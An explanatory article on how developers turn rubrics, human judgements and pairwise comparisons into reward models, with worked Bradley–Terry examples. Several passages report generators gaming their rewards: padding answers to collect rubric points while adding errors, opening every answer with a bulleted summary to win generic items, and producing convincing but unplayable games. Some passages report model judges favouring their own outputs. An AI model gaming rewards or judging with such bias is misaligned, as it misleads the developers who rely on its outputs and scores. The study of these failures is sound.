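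Hidden context is a more serious worry, since a trained model can pick up clues that have nothing to do with quality. In data from a cartoon caption contest, only the finalists' captions, as supplied by the publisher, had typographic quotation marks. A simple test using only the formatting could separate finalists from other entries with a score of 0.996. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and corrected for them. For story upvotes, this lowered the trained model's score from 0.79 towards 0.73, much closer to the 0.67 that the programs and rubric reached but still above it. They also estimated, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, that a longer search for rubric items would add almost nothing for stories.

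Some of the remaining gap between the trained model and the rubric is probably still due to missing context. Two people looked at texts that the model had rated much higher than the rubric did, and found that many were clearly written, had a twist or did something new. The model's training had included thousands of other texts from the same source, whereas the marker was given one text at a time, with nothing to show that a premise was fresh. Spangher and colleagues count this context as part of what people learn by belonging to a field. But it can be put into words, since anyone who had read the other stories could say that this one was new.

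No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so the remaining 43% for stories is better read as what automatically generated checklists missed than as what words cannot express. The study also covered only texts, so it doesn't show how much of a chair's plausibility a checklist could capture.

The omissions follow a pattern. When the researchers had models write new stories, the rubric-based predictor gave higher rankings to stories with escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model gave higher rankings to stories with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt, about a necromancer, the top story in each ranking came around tenth out of 22 in the other. A generator trained on the rubric would presumably produce more escalation and dialogue, but the researchers left that experiment to future work.

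### What happens when a generator trains on the list

Mahmoud and colleagues ran such an experiment with medical and science questions. They trained a small, 7-billion-parameter language model using a separate rubric for each question, first with a weak marker and then again with a strong one. The weak marker was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, marked the same answers but had no influence on the training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

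Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items for which answers had just started to receive credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share measures how much of the apparent new progress was false. With the weak marker, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak marker.

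The results of an outside test, HealthBench, matched the panel's. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak marker improved on it until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong marker kept nearly all of its gain.

The markers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the answer about the seasons can illustrate. Sometimes a marker gave full credit when the answer met only part of an item. If the item were "explains that tilt causes the seasons and distance from the sun does not", it might accept an answer that mentioned only tilt. Sometimes it credited a point that the answer only implied. For example, it could credit an answer that mentioned tilt with explaining that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. And sometimes it accepted a related point instead of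 the required one, such as the angle of the sun instead of the length of the day. The weak marker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

Even with accurate marking, the reward was not safe, because the rubrics left things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong marker with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Without the rubrics, the panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for completeness, but fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness, from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness, and from 4.9 to 3.9 for overall quality.

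The likely reason is the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Under such a rubric, every extra sentence is another chance to score points, and a false statement next to a true one loses few points or none. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

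This explanation rests on correlations, since nobody retrained the model with a different balance of weights, but one comparison supports it. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. On HealthBench questions, the judges with and without rubrics agreed about which model was better 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original questions.

All the judges in these comparisons were language models, which have biases of their own. Those without rubrics were still told to score completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. In effect, the experiment compared a detailed list with a short general one that named the qualities the detailed list neglected. The models on the panel matched medical and science experts fairly well when marking single items, but no person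 compared whole answers. The result is therefore good evidence that training made answers worse on qualities missing from the rubrics, but weaker evidence that a doctor would have preferred the original model.

### Good lists and bad lists

The rubrics in that experiment were incomplete, but a rubric can also mislead a judge. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) had two small language models choose the better answer in 300 pairs where the worse answer was more polished, with and without rubrics that the same models had written. Without a rubric, the stronger model was right 61.0% of the time. Good rubrics raised this to 74.7%, and poor ones lowered it to 49.3%, about chance. The weaker model went from 50.3% to 58.5% with good rubrics and 39.6% with poor ones. Rubrics picked at random made almost no difference to either model.

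These figures probably exaggerate what a developer could achieve by choosing rubrics carefully. GPT-5 sorted the good rubrics from the poor ones partly by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, and a developer with a new pair of answers doesn't know which is right. The harm from poor rubrics is still worrying, because a developer can't tell from reading a plausible list that it will mislead.

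To address this, Kawabata and Sugawara used recorded preferences to learn which rubrics help. For each pair of responses, they had a model write 16 rubrics and measured whether each one moved a judge towards the recorded choice or away from it. They then trained a rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics and a judge to recognise and ignore misleading ones. Compared with judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for the weaker model and from 74.7% to 78.5% for the stronger one.

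*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses recorded preferences to improve both the rubrics and the judge. In its system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a rubric after seeing only the question, and another uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Both models first learn to imitate machine-written rubrics and judgements. They then take turns training, starting with the judge, and are rewarded when the choice matches the recorded one. They alternate because a judge learns poorly while the rubrics keep changing. The average gain on reward-model benchmarks was 4.7%. Neither system needs anyone to write down the criterion, but both inherit the faults of the recorded choices. If the people or models who made those choices tended to pick the longer answer, a rubric that rewards length will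 look helpful.

Another approach keeps the list but makes it harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that the same generic items, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many questions. A generator can earn credit on all of those questions by learning to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. To prevent this, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step, and mark all the answers to one question on the same remaining items so that the scores stay comparable. They also tried dropping near-duplicate items together, because two items dropped separately, each with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time.

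Randomly dropping about half the checklist items reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In the science experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the training marker's score kept rising with the full checklist, while a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. With items dropped, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points. This is expected, because dropping items at random makes shortcuts less reliable but can't penalise rambling if no item on the checklist does.

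### Mixing rules with judges

Some parts of a criterion may suit a program and others a rubric or a direct comparison. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) combined all three to train a small model to design web pages. A page that fails to build or display properly gets no reward. Otherwise, programs measure properties such as the contrast between text and background, models mark the page against a rubric, and a judge compares it with other attempts at the same task.

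In one example, a page scored 0.93 for working correctly, 0.89 on the measurements, 0.76 on the rubric and 0.67 for its win rate against the other attempts. The first score had a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, for a weighted total of 0.79. A small penalty for length and extra editing steps reduced the reward to 0.77.

The most useful part of the design is the test of what may count towards the reward. A measurement had to match expert designers' judgements on at least 85% of pairs. Its score had to drop when someone broke the relevant design principle and recover after a repair. The researchers also built pages to cheat each measurement, and it could score these above good pages in no more than 20% of cases. It also had to give stable results when repeated. Only 7 of the 16 measurements and 6 of the 10 rubric dimensions passed.

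The checks that passed mostly concerned explicit standards or faults that designers name consistently, such as poor contrast and inconsistent components. The checklist was weakest on composition, or how the page works as a whole, where the checks for alignment and for the grouping of related elements both failed. The grouping check was also supposed to catch pages that pass the spacing check only because every gap is the same size, so that safeguard was lost.

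Expert designers preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60% of 400 blind comparisons, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Without tools to inspect and revise its page, the trained model kept only 35% of its gain on the automatic quality score. Its pages also became slightly less distinctive. The measures meant to discourage generic pages could not pass a test of agreement with experts, because unusual pages are not necessarily good. When the task was to follow a particular artistic style, 80% of the reward therefore came from model judges, which favoured safe, conventional designs.

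### When a checklist beats a bare comparison

The main advantage of a checklist is that people can read it and change it. If a generator starts to pad its answers with disclaimers, a developer can see which items reward the disclaimers and lower the weights of those items. With a reward model trained on comparisons alone, the developer would see only that the padded answers score well.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of correction into a procedure. Each item must test one thing, have a clear condition for passing, and make sense without the other items. To find gaps, they have a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might pass. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists what is wrong with them, and any defect the rubric missed becomes a new item. They also have a model write an answer that satisfies every item, and ask the reviewer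 what it would still need to be good. Then they delete items that a weaker model's answers pass clearly more often than a stronger model's. The resulting rubrics matched expert-written rubrics' rankings of answers 9% better than the best competing method did. The deletion step assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, so if that model also rambles more, the procedure could keep items that reward rambling.

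The same procedure would work for the picture of a chair whose front legs merge. Once someone notices the fault, they can add the item "two legs merge between the seat and the floor" with a large negative weight. As with repairs to a formula, this is worthwhile only if the same few faults keep coming back.

A checklist can also let a more capable model guide a weaker judge. In Kawabata and Sugawara's benchmarks, their weaker judge averaged 55.0% without a rubric, 52.8% with rubrics written by the small model it was trained from, and 70.4% with rubrics from a model four times as large. The stronger judge gained much less from the larger model's rubrics, going from 74.7% to 78.4%. Some of this help may have come from rubrics that passed on the larger model's own verdict. The rubric writer in C2 sees both answers before it writes, and if the larger model did too, it could favour one through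 its choice of items.

A checklist is therefore most useful when the important faults are few and easy to name, or when its author understands the task better than the marker does. Comparing without a checklist is the safer starting point for a short story, because rhythm and voice matter and the best automatic lists captured only 57% of what predicts readers' votes. A developer who is unsure can have the same model choose between a few hundred pairs that people have already judged, with and without the list. If the list doesn't bring the model's choices closer to people's, it should not be part of the reward.

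## Choosing the judges and the question they answer

A developer who uses human judgement instead of formulas and checklists still has to write the question the judges will answer. That question serves as the specification, because the reward model learns from the judges' answers and the generator learns from the reward model.

The question judges answer affects what a reward model learns from them. Suppose a judge sees two pictures. One shows a carved walnut armchair in evening light, with an armrest that passes through the back. The other shows a squat plywood stool under a strip lamp, with every joint in the right place. Most people will probably pick the armchair if asked "Which do you prefer?", but anyone who looks carefully will pick the stool if asked "Which object could be built?" Both answers are honest, but a reward model trained on answers to the first question would learn to give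 walnut and evening light high scores, while one trained on answers to the second might learn something about joints.

With a narrow question, researchers can also tell judges what to ignore. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe TasteBench, a test of whether models can tell good design from bad. They ask experts which option is better crafted, more coherent or more appropriate to the brief, and rule out popularity and controversy as reasons. This seems sensible, but they used only one wording, so their results can't show how much that wording helped.

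*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a question's wording. Ten professional designers compared posters, logos and similar work from four image generators. Two of the study's nine questions were about typography. One asked about craft, such as font choice and spacing, and the other asked whether the text the client wanted was there and correctly spelled. Two designers picked the same winner about 56% of the time on craft and 61% on correctness, where chance would give 50%. Different designers answered the two questions, about different briefs, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

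Judges must also be able to answer the question from what they see. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that learned to write educational games that looked convincing but were unplayable. Its developers now run each page and test the controls, because a game's appearance doesn't show whether it can be played. Similarly, a single front view of a chair may not show whether it has back legs.

### Comparing and rating

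Besides comparing outputs in pairs, judges can rate a single output with a number or rank several in order. Ranking four chairs settles six pairs at once. Judges can also mark the flawed region of an output, for example by circling the place where two chair legs merge. This gives the developer much more information than a low score does, but it takes longer, and some faults have no specific location, such as proportions that are slightly wrong throughout the chair.

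Ratings seem to contain more information than comparisons. A rating from 0 to 100 can take many values and a comparison only two, and checking which of two ratings is higher turns them into a comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this reasoning in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and chose which had the higher number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors.

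| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Time comparing | Time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
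| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors in every task, so people evidently don't compare two things by rating each one in their heads and subtracting. But the advantage was small in the last two tasks, which are the most like judging a chair or a story. Those tasks had no right answers, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. The times make comparing look a little faster than it was, because they are for the whole task and the workers who compared probably gave fewer answers, since each comparison deals with two items.

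Shah and colleagues also calculated that, with both methods, the error in the final scores shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. Comparisons are therefore better only if each one is reliable enough to make up for carrying less information. The theory gives only a very rough break-even point, and they recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known.

Other experiments mostly favour comparisons, but not by much. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged the gestures of animated speakers. They agreed with each other more when comparing, and took 25 seconds per judgement, against 31 when rating, but the researchers concluded that both methods can give similar results. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), workers judged ten paintings by three methods, then chose the resulting ranking that best fitted their taste. Of roughly 600 workers, 243 chose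 the ranking from comparisons, which had required 45 judgements from each worker, while giving stars required ten.

Comparisons can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports tests of models that judge recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed one judge's rating of it. But when the same judge compared the padded clip with the original, its preference for the padded one fell to 0.069, where 0.5 would mean indifference. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties. A person who has to choose between two equally good chairs might likewise decide by the colour of the wall behind them.

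Combining ratings with comparisons avoids some of these drawbacks. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), participants first rated how pleasant a set of sensations on the skin felt, then compared only those whose ratings were less than two points apart. This saves time because judges compare only the pairs that the ratings don't clearly separate.

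### Anchors, sides, ties and bad pairs

Ratings depend on what the judge has seen before, an example of *anchoring*. An ordinary kitchen chair may get 9 out of 10 after ten broken chairs, but 5 after ten showroom pieces. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even a trained judge's scale can vary from day to day. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite research suggesting that this happens because judges must hold the scale in working memory, where it shifts. Comparisons largely avoid this because the judge applies the same standard to both chairs at once. A developer who needs ratings can show the items in a different random order to each judge, and include the same few chairs in every session to see whether their ratings drift. Names can be anchors too, so Zhu and colleagues hid which generator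 had made each design.

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose whichever item is on the left or comes first. The usual remedy is to randomize the positions. Wu and colleagues found that the experts' preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs in their own pilot. A program could have matched the experts' choices that often by always picking the first item, or 91.2% of the time by looking for a telltale word in the file names. A reward model trained on such data could learn to do the same.

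The developer must decide whether judges can call a close pair a tie. Some judges will use ties to avoid thinking, but without ties some of their choices will be guesses. Zhu and colleagues allowed no ties and had five designers judge each pair. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. If they had all chosen at random, the expected figures would be 6%, 31% and 63%. A three-to-two split is therefore weak evidence that either design is better, and a developer who records only the winner can't tell these pairs from the unanimous ones.

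Comparisons also don't show whether the winner is good enough. If one chair has merged legs and the other has no seat, the judge still has to pick a winner, and the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent chairs. Ratings can have the reverse problem. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*, Dolan (2026) found that the models ranked faces well but gave them inflated ratings. Comparisons remove this kind of inflation.

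One possible fix is to ask a separate question about each item, such as "Could this be built?" In two of their nine sets of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues had designers flag every image as having no, minor or major invented content. The designers agreed even less about the flags than about the rankings. One designer flagged major faults in 3% of images and another in 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether a fault was minor or absent, so asking only about severe faults might work better.

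### Measuring agreement

If two judges agree on 80% of chairs, how good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges sort 100 pictures into plausible and implausible, and each puts 50 in each pile. If they sorted at random, they would both say "plausible" for about 25 pictures and both say "implausible" for about 25, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. If each judge instead calls 90 of the pictures plausible, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80% agreement gives a κ of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

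Kappa doesn't correct for easy questions. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people chose which of two captions better matched an image. They agreed 95% of the time, with a κ of 0.85, but the researchers point out that many pairs differed greatly in quality. The judges in the TasteBench pilot agreed perfectly about books, brands and technical designs. Wu and colleagues treat this as a fault in the benchmark, because pairs that easy can't distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

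*Kendall's τ* is a common measure of how well two judges' rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two judges rank four chairs and agree on four of the six pairs, τ is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Random rankings give a τ of 0 on average.

A developer should also measure how well a judge agrees with herself, by showing her some pairs again with the sides swapped, after enough other work that she won't remember them. If she has a settled preference and her choice matches it 90% of the time, both choices will match it 81% of the time and both will miss it 1% of the time, so she will agree with herself on 82% of pairs. Two equally careless judges with the same taste would also agree on only 82%. If two judges who are each this consistent agree on only 60%, carelessness can't explain the gap, and they probably want different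 things.

### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

Zhu and colleagues compared agreement among their designers with agreement among people judging food, films and photorealistic generated images. To make the comparison fair, they took groups of five judges and four items from each of the larger collections.

| What people ranked | Average τ | Pairs two judges order alike |
|---|---|---|
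| Photograph-like images, for quality | 0.30 | 65% |
| Designs, for correct text | 0.22 | 61% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% |
| Designs, average of all nine questions | 0.15 | 58% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% |
| Designs, for colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% |

Professional designers thus agreed about designs roughly as much as people agree about sushi and films, and much less than people agree about image quality. This low agreement could reflect differences in taste, where neither person is wrong, or it could mean that the four generators were about equally good, which would make the choice hard even for people with identical taste.

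The consistency of each designer's choices suggests that the designers disagreed because their tastes differed. Each designer compared all the pairs among the four designs for a brief, and no designer's choices ever went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random choices would contain a circle for more than 60% of briefs, so each designer seems to have had a definite order in mind. This is only suggestive, because the interface stopped once a designer's ranking was settled, and consistency within a few minutes doesn't show that a designer would choose the same way a week later.

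Zhu and colleagues also looked for circles in the majority's choices and found no more than chance would produce. They conclude that the designers shared a weak common order and did not belong to opposing camps. Many camps would likely produce circles, but if three designers on a panel of five love ornament and two hate it, the majority always follows the three and no circle appears. The test could easily miss a division like this.

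When a question has a right answer, most disagreement is error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 simple puzzles to four people. About 20% of the answers were wrong, and a reviewer blamed nearly all of these on the person rather than the puzzle. The majority was sometimes wrong too, so a vote would not have corrected every error. When one puzzle asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

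"Which object could be built?" is closer to these puzzles, and "Which do you prefer?" is closer to sushi. When two judges disagree about a chair, the developer can point to the armrest that passes through the back and ask the one who chose it to look again. If she says that she hadn't noticed, the disagreement was an error, and more time or more judges would help. If she noticed and likes the chair anyway, then more judges will only show how common her taste is. (She may also have been answering the wrong question.)

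### Crowds, experts and one person

A crowd is suitable when the criterion is how something looks to ordinary people. Most people can see that two chair legs merge, but fewer can tell whether a slender joint would hold. Hardly anyone outside chemistry can say whether a molecule is worth making, so Novartis asked its own chemists. Experts cost more, though not always prohibitively. Zhu and colleagues paid about $90 an hour for about 145 hours, or about 60 cents for each of 21,600 choices.

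Crowd judgements can't simply replace expert ones. HPSv2.1, a scoring model trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, agreed with the majority of the designers on only 54.3% of pairs in TASTE. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1% with far less data. HPSv2.1's training images were mainly photograph-like, so the difference may come from the kind of image as much as from who judged it.

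At the other extreme, a developer can train a reward model on one person's taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate reward model for each of the five judges, then tested how often each reward model could pick the idea that a given judge had rated higher.

| Whose ratings | Own reward model | Other researcher's | Language models' |
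|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 77% | 75% | 54–67% |
| Second researcher | 80% | 75% | 46–62% |

The two researchers lose only two to five percentage points when they use each other's reward models, so pooling their ratings would probably do little harm. Replacing their ratings with a language model's scores would do much more harm. Part of that gap may come from a difference in inputs, because the reward models trained on the language models' scores also received a review of the literature, while the researchers' reward models received only the request and the idea. Personal reward models aren't always worth the trouble, and having two people rate the same items is enough to find out whether they are.

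Gu and colleagues then trained a small generator on each person's reward model. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older and larger model, the first researcher preferred the personal generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since chance alone would produce at least 19 wins about one time in ten. Also, a researcher may like an idea that wouldn't succeed as a project.

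Pooling does the most harm when the same minority of judges always disagrees with the majority. Suppose three of five judges always prefer ornate chairs and two always prefer plain ones. Ornate chairs win every vote, so the reward model scores them higher and the generator learns to make only ornate chairs, although 40% of the judges would have chosen plain ones every time. Recording each result as 60% instead of as a win narrows the gap in scores, but ornate chairs still score higher, and the generator is trained to maximize its score.

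The outvoted minority may also be the people who know most. If nine members of the public and one joiner judge a chair with an impossible joint, the joiner's objection looks like noise in a vote of nine to one. A developer can guard against both losses by keeping each judge's answers separate and labelling them with what the judge knows. The developer can then fit a score to each group and look at the chairs on which the scores differ most to see whose judgement the pooled score would have discarded.

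### Models as judges

Language models that can read images are much cheaper than designers, and many developers already use them as judges. Their agreement with people varies widely between tests. Zhu and colleagues tested six openly available models on the TASTE pairs, and the models agreed with the designers' majority only 51% to 54% of the time. Position bias caused much of the problem. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models chose the same side as before, and therefore the other image, on 44% to 87% of pairs. Even when a model chose the same image both times, it agreed with the designers only 55% to 66% of the time.

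In TasteBench, by contrast, five models agreed with the experts on 84% to 91% of visual pairs and on every pair in the other three fields, even after Wu and colleagues shuffled the sides. Those were the easy pairs, on which the experts had also agreed perfectly. A model judge's high score therefore means little without a person's score on the same pairs. The TASTE results have a different limitation, since all six models are small compared with the best available in late 2026.

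A model judge's results can also be hard to interpret. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging and other designs, and gave them to six image generators. A single model then scored the generated designs and the award winners without being told which was which. One generator, ArtArk, scored higher on average than the award winners. This might mean that ArtArk designs better than prize-winning professionals, or that the judge gives more weight to a polished finish than award juries do. Designers would have to compare the same images to settle it, preferably designers with no connection to ArtArk, because the benchmark's code is published under an account named ArtArk-AI.

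Models may also favour their own work. This is difficult to establish, because a model that writes the better story should prefer it. The preference is a bias only if somebody else has reason to think the rejected work is better, and people can often supply that reason. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the group's style, while a staff designer drew a clean one. A model that preferred its own chart in such a case would be biased.

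More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own outputs and sometimes increased it. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories favoured those from their own family only slightly. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task. Developers can easily avoid the worst of it by never letting a model judge its own outputs against a person's.

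Models' most serious weakness as judges of chairs may be that they misperceive images. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, better than the 91% individual people scored when tested on a quarter of the questions. But 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models came from misperceiving an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, often where one object partly hid another. A judge of chairs has to count legs that cross in front of each other and see where they meet the seat.

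Giving the models more time to reason hardly improved their scores on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues scored each model on how often it answered four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones. They chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

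A panel of different models only partly solves the problem, because their mistakes overlap. In one group of four near-identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while they rarely failed on the other three, so a panel of those models would have been confidently wrong. People find different things hard. In the same study, they were least accurate on logic and most accurate on pictures. So a developer who uses models to judge thousands of chairs should have people check a sample that includes plenty of crossed and half-hidden legs, as well as chairs on which all the models agree.

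## Turning pairwise choices into a score

The judges produce a list of choices, such as "chair A over chair B", but training requires a score for every chair. Developers look for the scores that would make the recorded choices most likely, which requires a formula connecting scores to choices. Counting wins instead would underrate a chair that happened to be compared with better ones, and would give no score to a chair that nobody judged.

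### From noisy impressions to a formula

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. A judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different days may prefer each of them once. Thurstone's explanation was that how good a sample seems to the judge varies somewhat from one occasion to the next around a typical level, which is the sample's score. The judge picks whichever sample seems better at the time.

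Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two impressions then follows a bell curve as well, centred on the gap between the two scores. In the simplest case, every item's impressions vary independently and by the same amount, σ. If a and b are the scores of chairs A and B, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √2σ)

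where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. Two equal chairs each win half the time, and as the gap grows the better one wins nearly always.

The *Bradley–Terry model* keeps this idea but replaces the bell curve with one that has almost the same shape and a simpler formula. (Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to rank players in tournaments.) It gives each chair a positive strength and assumes that chairs win in proportion to their strengths, so a chair of strength 3 beats a chair of strength 1 three times out of four. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers usually write the strengths as eᵃ and eᵇ, so that the scores a and b can be any numbers, positive or negative:

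P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by eᵃ gives the second, which contains only the gap a − b. Solving for the gap gives

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Suppose that judges choose chair A over chair B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 62 of 100. The gap between the scores of A and B is ln(73/27), or 0.99, and the gap between B and C is ln(62/38), or 0.49. These gaps add, so A scores 1.48 above C and should beat it in about 82 of 100 comparisons. Thurstone's bell curve also predicts 82. The prediction is useful when judges haven't compared A with C, and having them do so tests the model.

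If A beats C only 70 times, no three scores can reproduce all the results. The best the model can do is compromise:

| Pair | Wins in 100 comparisons | Wins expected from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73 | 68 |
| B against C | 62 | 57 |
| A against C | 70 | 75 |

The compromise is off by between four and five wins on every pair. With 100 comparisons per pair, this could be chance, which would produce a mismatch at least this large about 9% of the time. The same percentages from 1,000 comparisons per pair would practically rule out chance. The most likely explanation would then be that the judges weigh different things in different pairs. For example, A and B might both be dining chairs, so people look at the joints, while C is an armchair, so people comparing it with A think about comfort.

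### Fitting the scores

To find the best scores, a developer needs a measure of how badly a given set of scores fits. The standard one is the *cross-entropy loss*. For each comparison, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made, and records its negative logarithm:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ ᵒᶠ ᶜʰᵒˢᵉⁿ ⁻ ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ ᵒᶠ ʳᵉʲᵉᶜᵗᵉᵈ⁾))

Fitting means adjusting the scores until the average loss is as low as possible. For chairs A and B, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. Widening the gap to 0.99 lowers the loss to its minimum, 0.58. Widening it further to 3 raises the loss to 0.86, which is worse than with a gap of zero, because the model then gives A a 95% chance of winning and each of the 27 judges who chose B adds a large loss. Minimising the loss therefore moves the model's predictions towards the proportions in which people chose.

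With a few chairs, the developer can keep a table of scores and adjust each one. A reward model replaces the table with a neural network that calculates a score from the chair. During training, the same network scores both chairs in a pair, and the developer adjusts its internal settings to reduce the loss. No chair needs to appear more than once, because what the network learns about joints from one pair affects its score for every other chair with joints. For text, Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Developers commonly train on each comparison only once, because repeated passes tend to make the network memorise individual pairs.

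### What the choices leave open

Adding ten to every score leaves the gaps between scores the same, and so leaves the predictions the same. The choices therefore can't determine where zero should be, and a score of 3 has meaning only relative to other scores. Developers often set the average score to zero, but this is a convention, and zero doesn't mark the boundary between plausible and implausible chairs.

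If nobody has compared the items in one group with those in another, the two groups' scores have separate zero points. When judges compare chairs only with chairs and tables only with tables, you can't tell from the scores whether the best table is better than the worst chair. Reward models for text have the same problem when judges only compare answers to the same question. The model still scores answers to different questions, but no judge's choice supports comparing those scores.

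The scale is also arbitrary. Thurstone's formula contains only the ratio of the gap to σ, so doubling both leaves every prediction the same. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by fixing the amount of noise, so a gap of one always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different unit, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The noise in the judges' choices sets the unit of the score, so a score gap depends on the judges as well as the chairs. Suppose the judges who chose A over B 73% of the time were guessing on a fifth of the pairs. They must have chosen A about 79% of the time when they paid attention, which would put the gap at 1.31 instead of 0.99. A developer who replaces a careless crowd with careful experts may therefore see all the gaps widen even if both groups have the same preferences.

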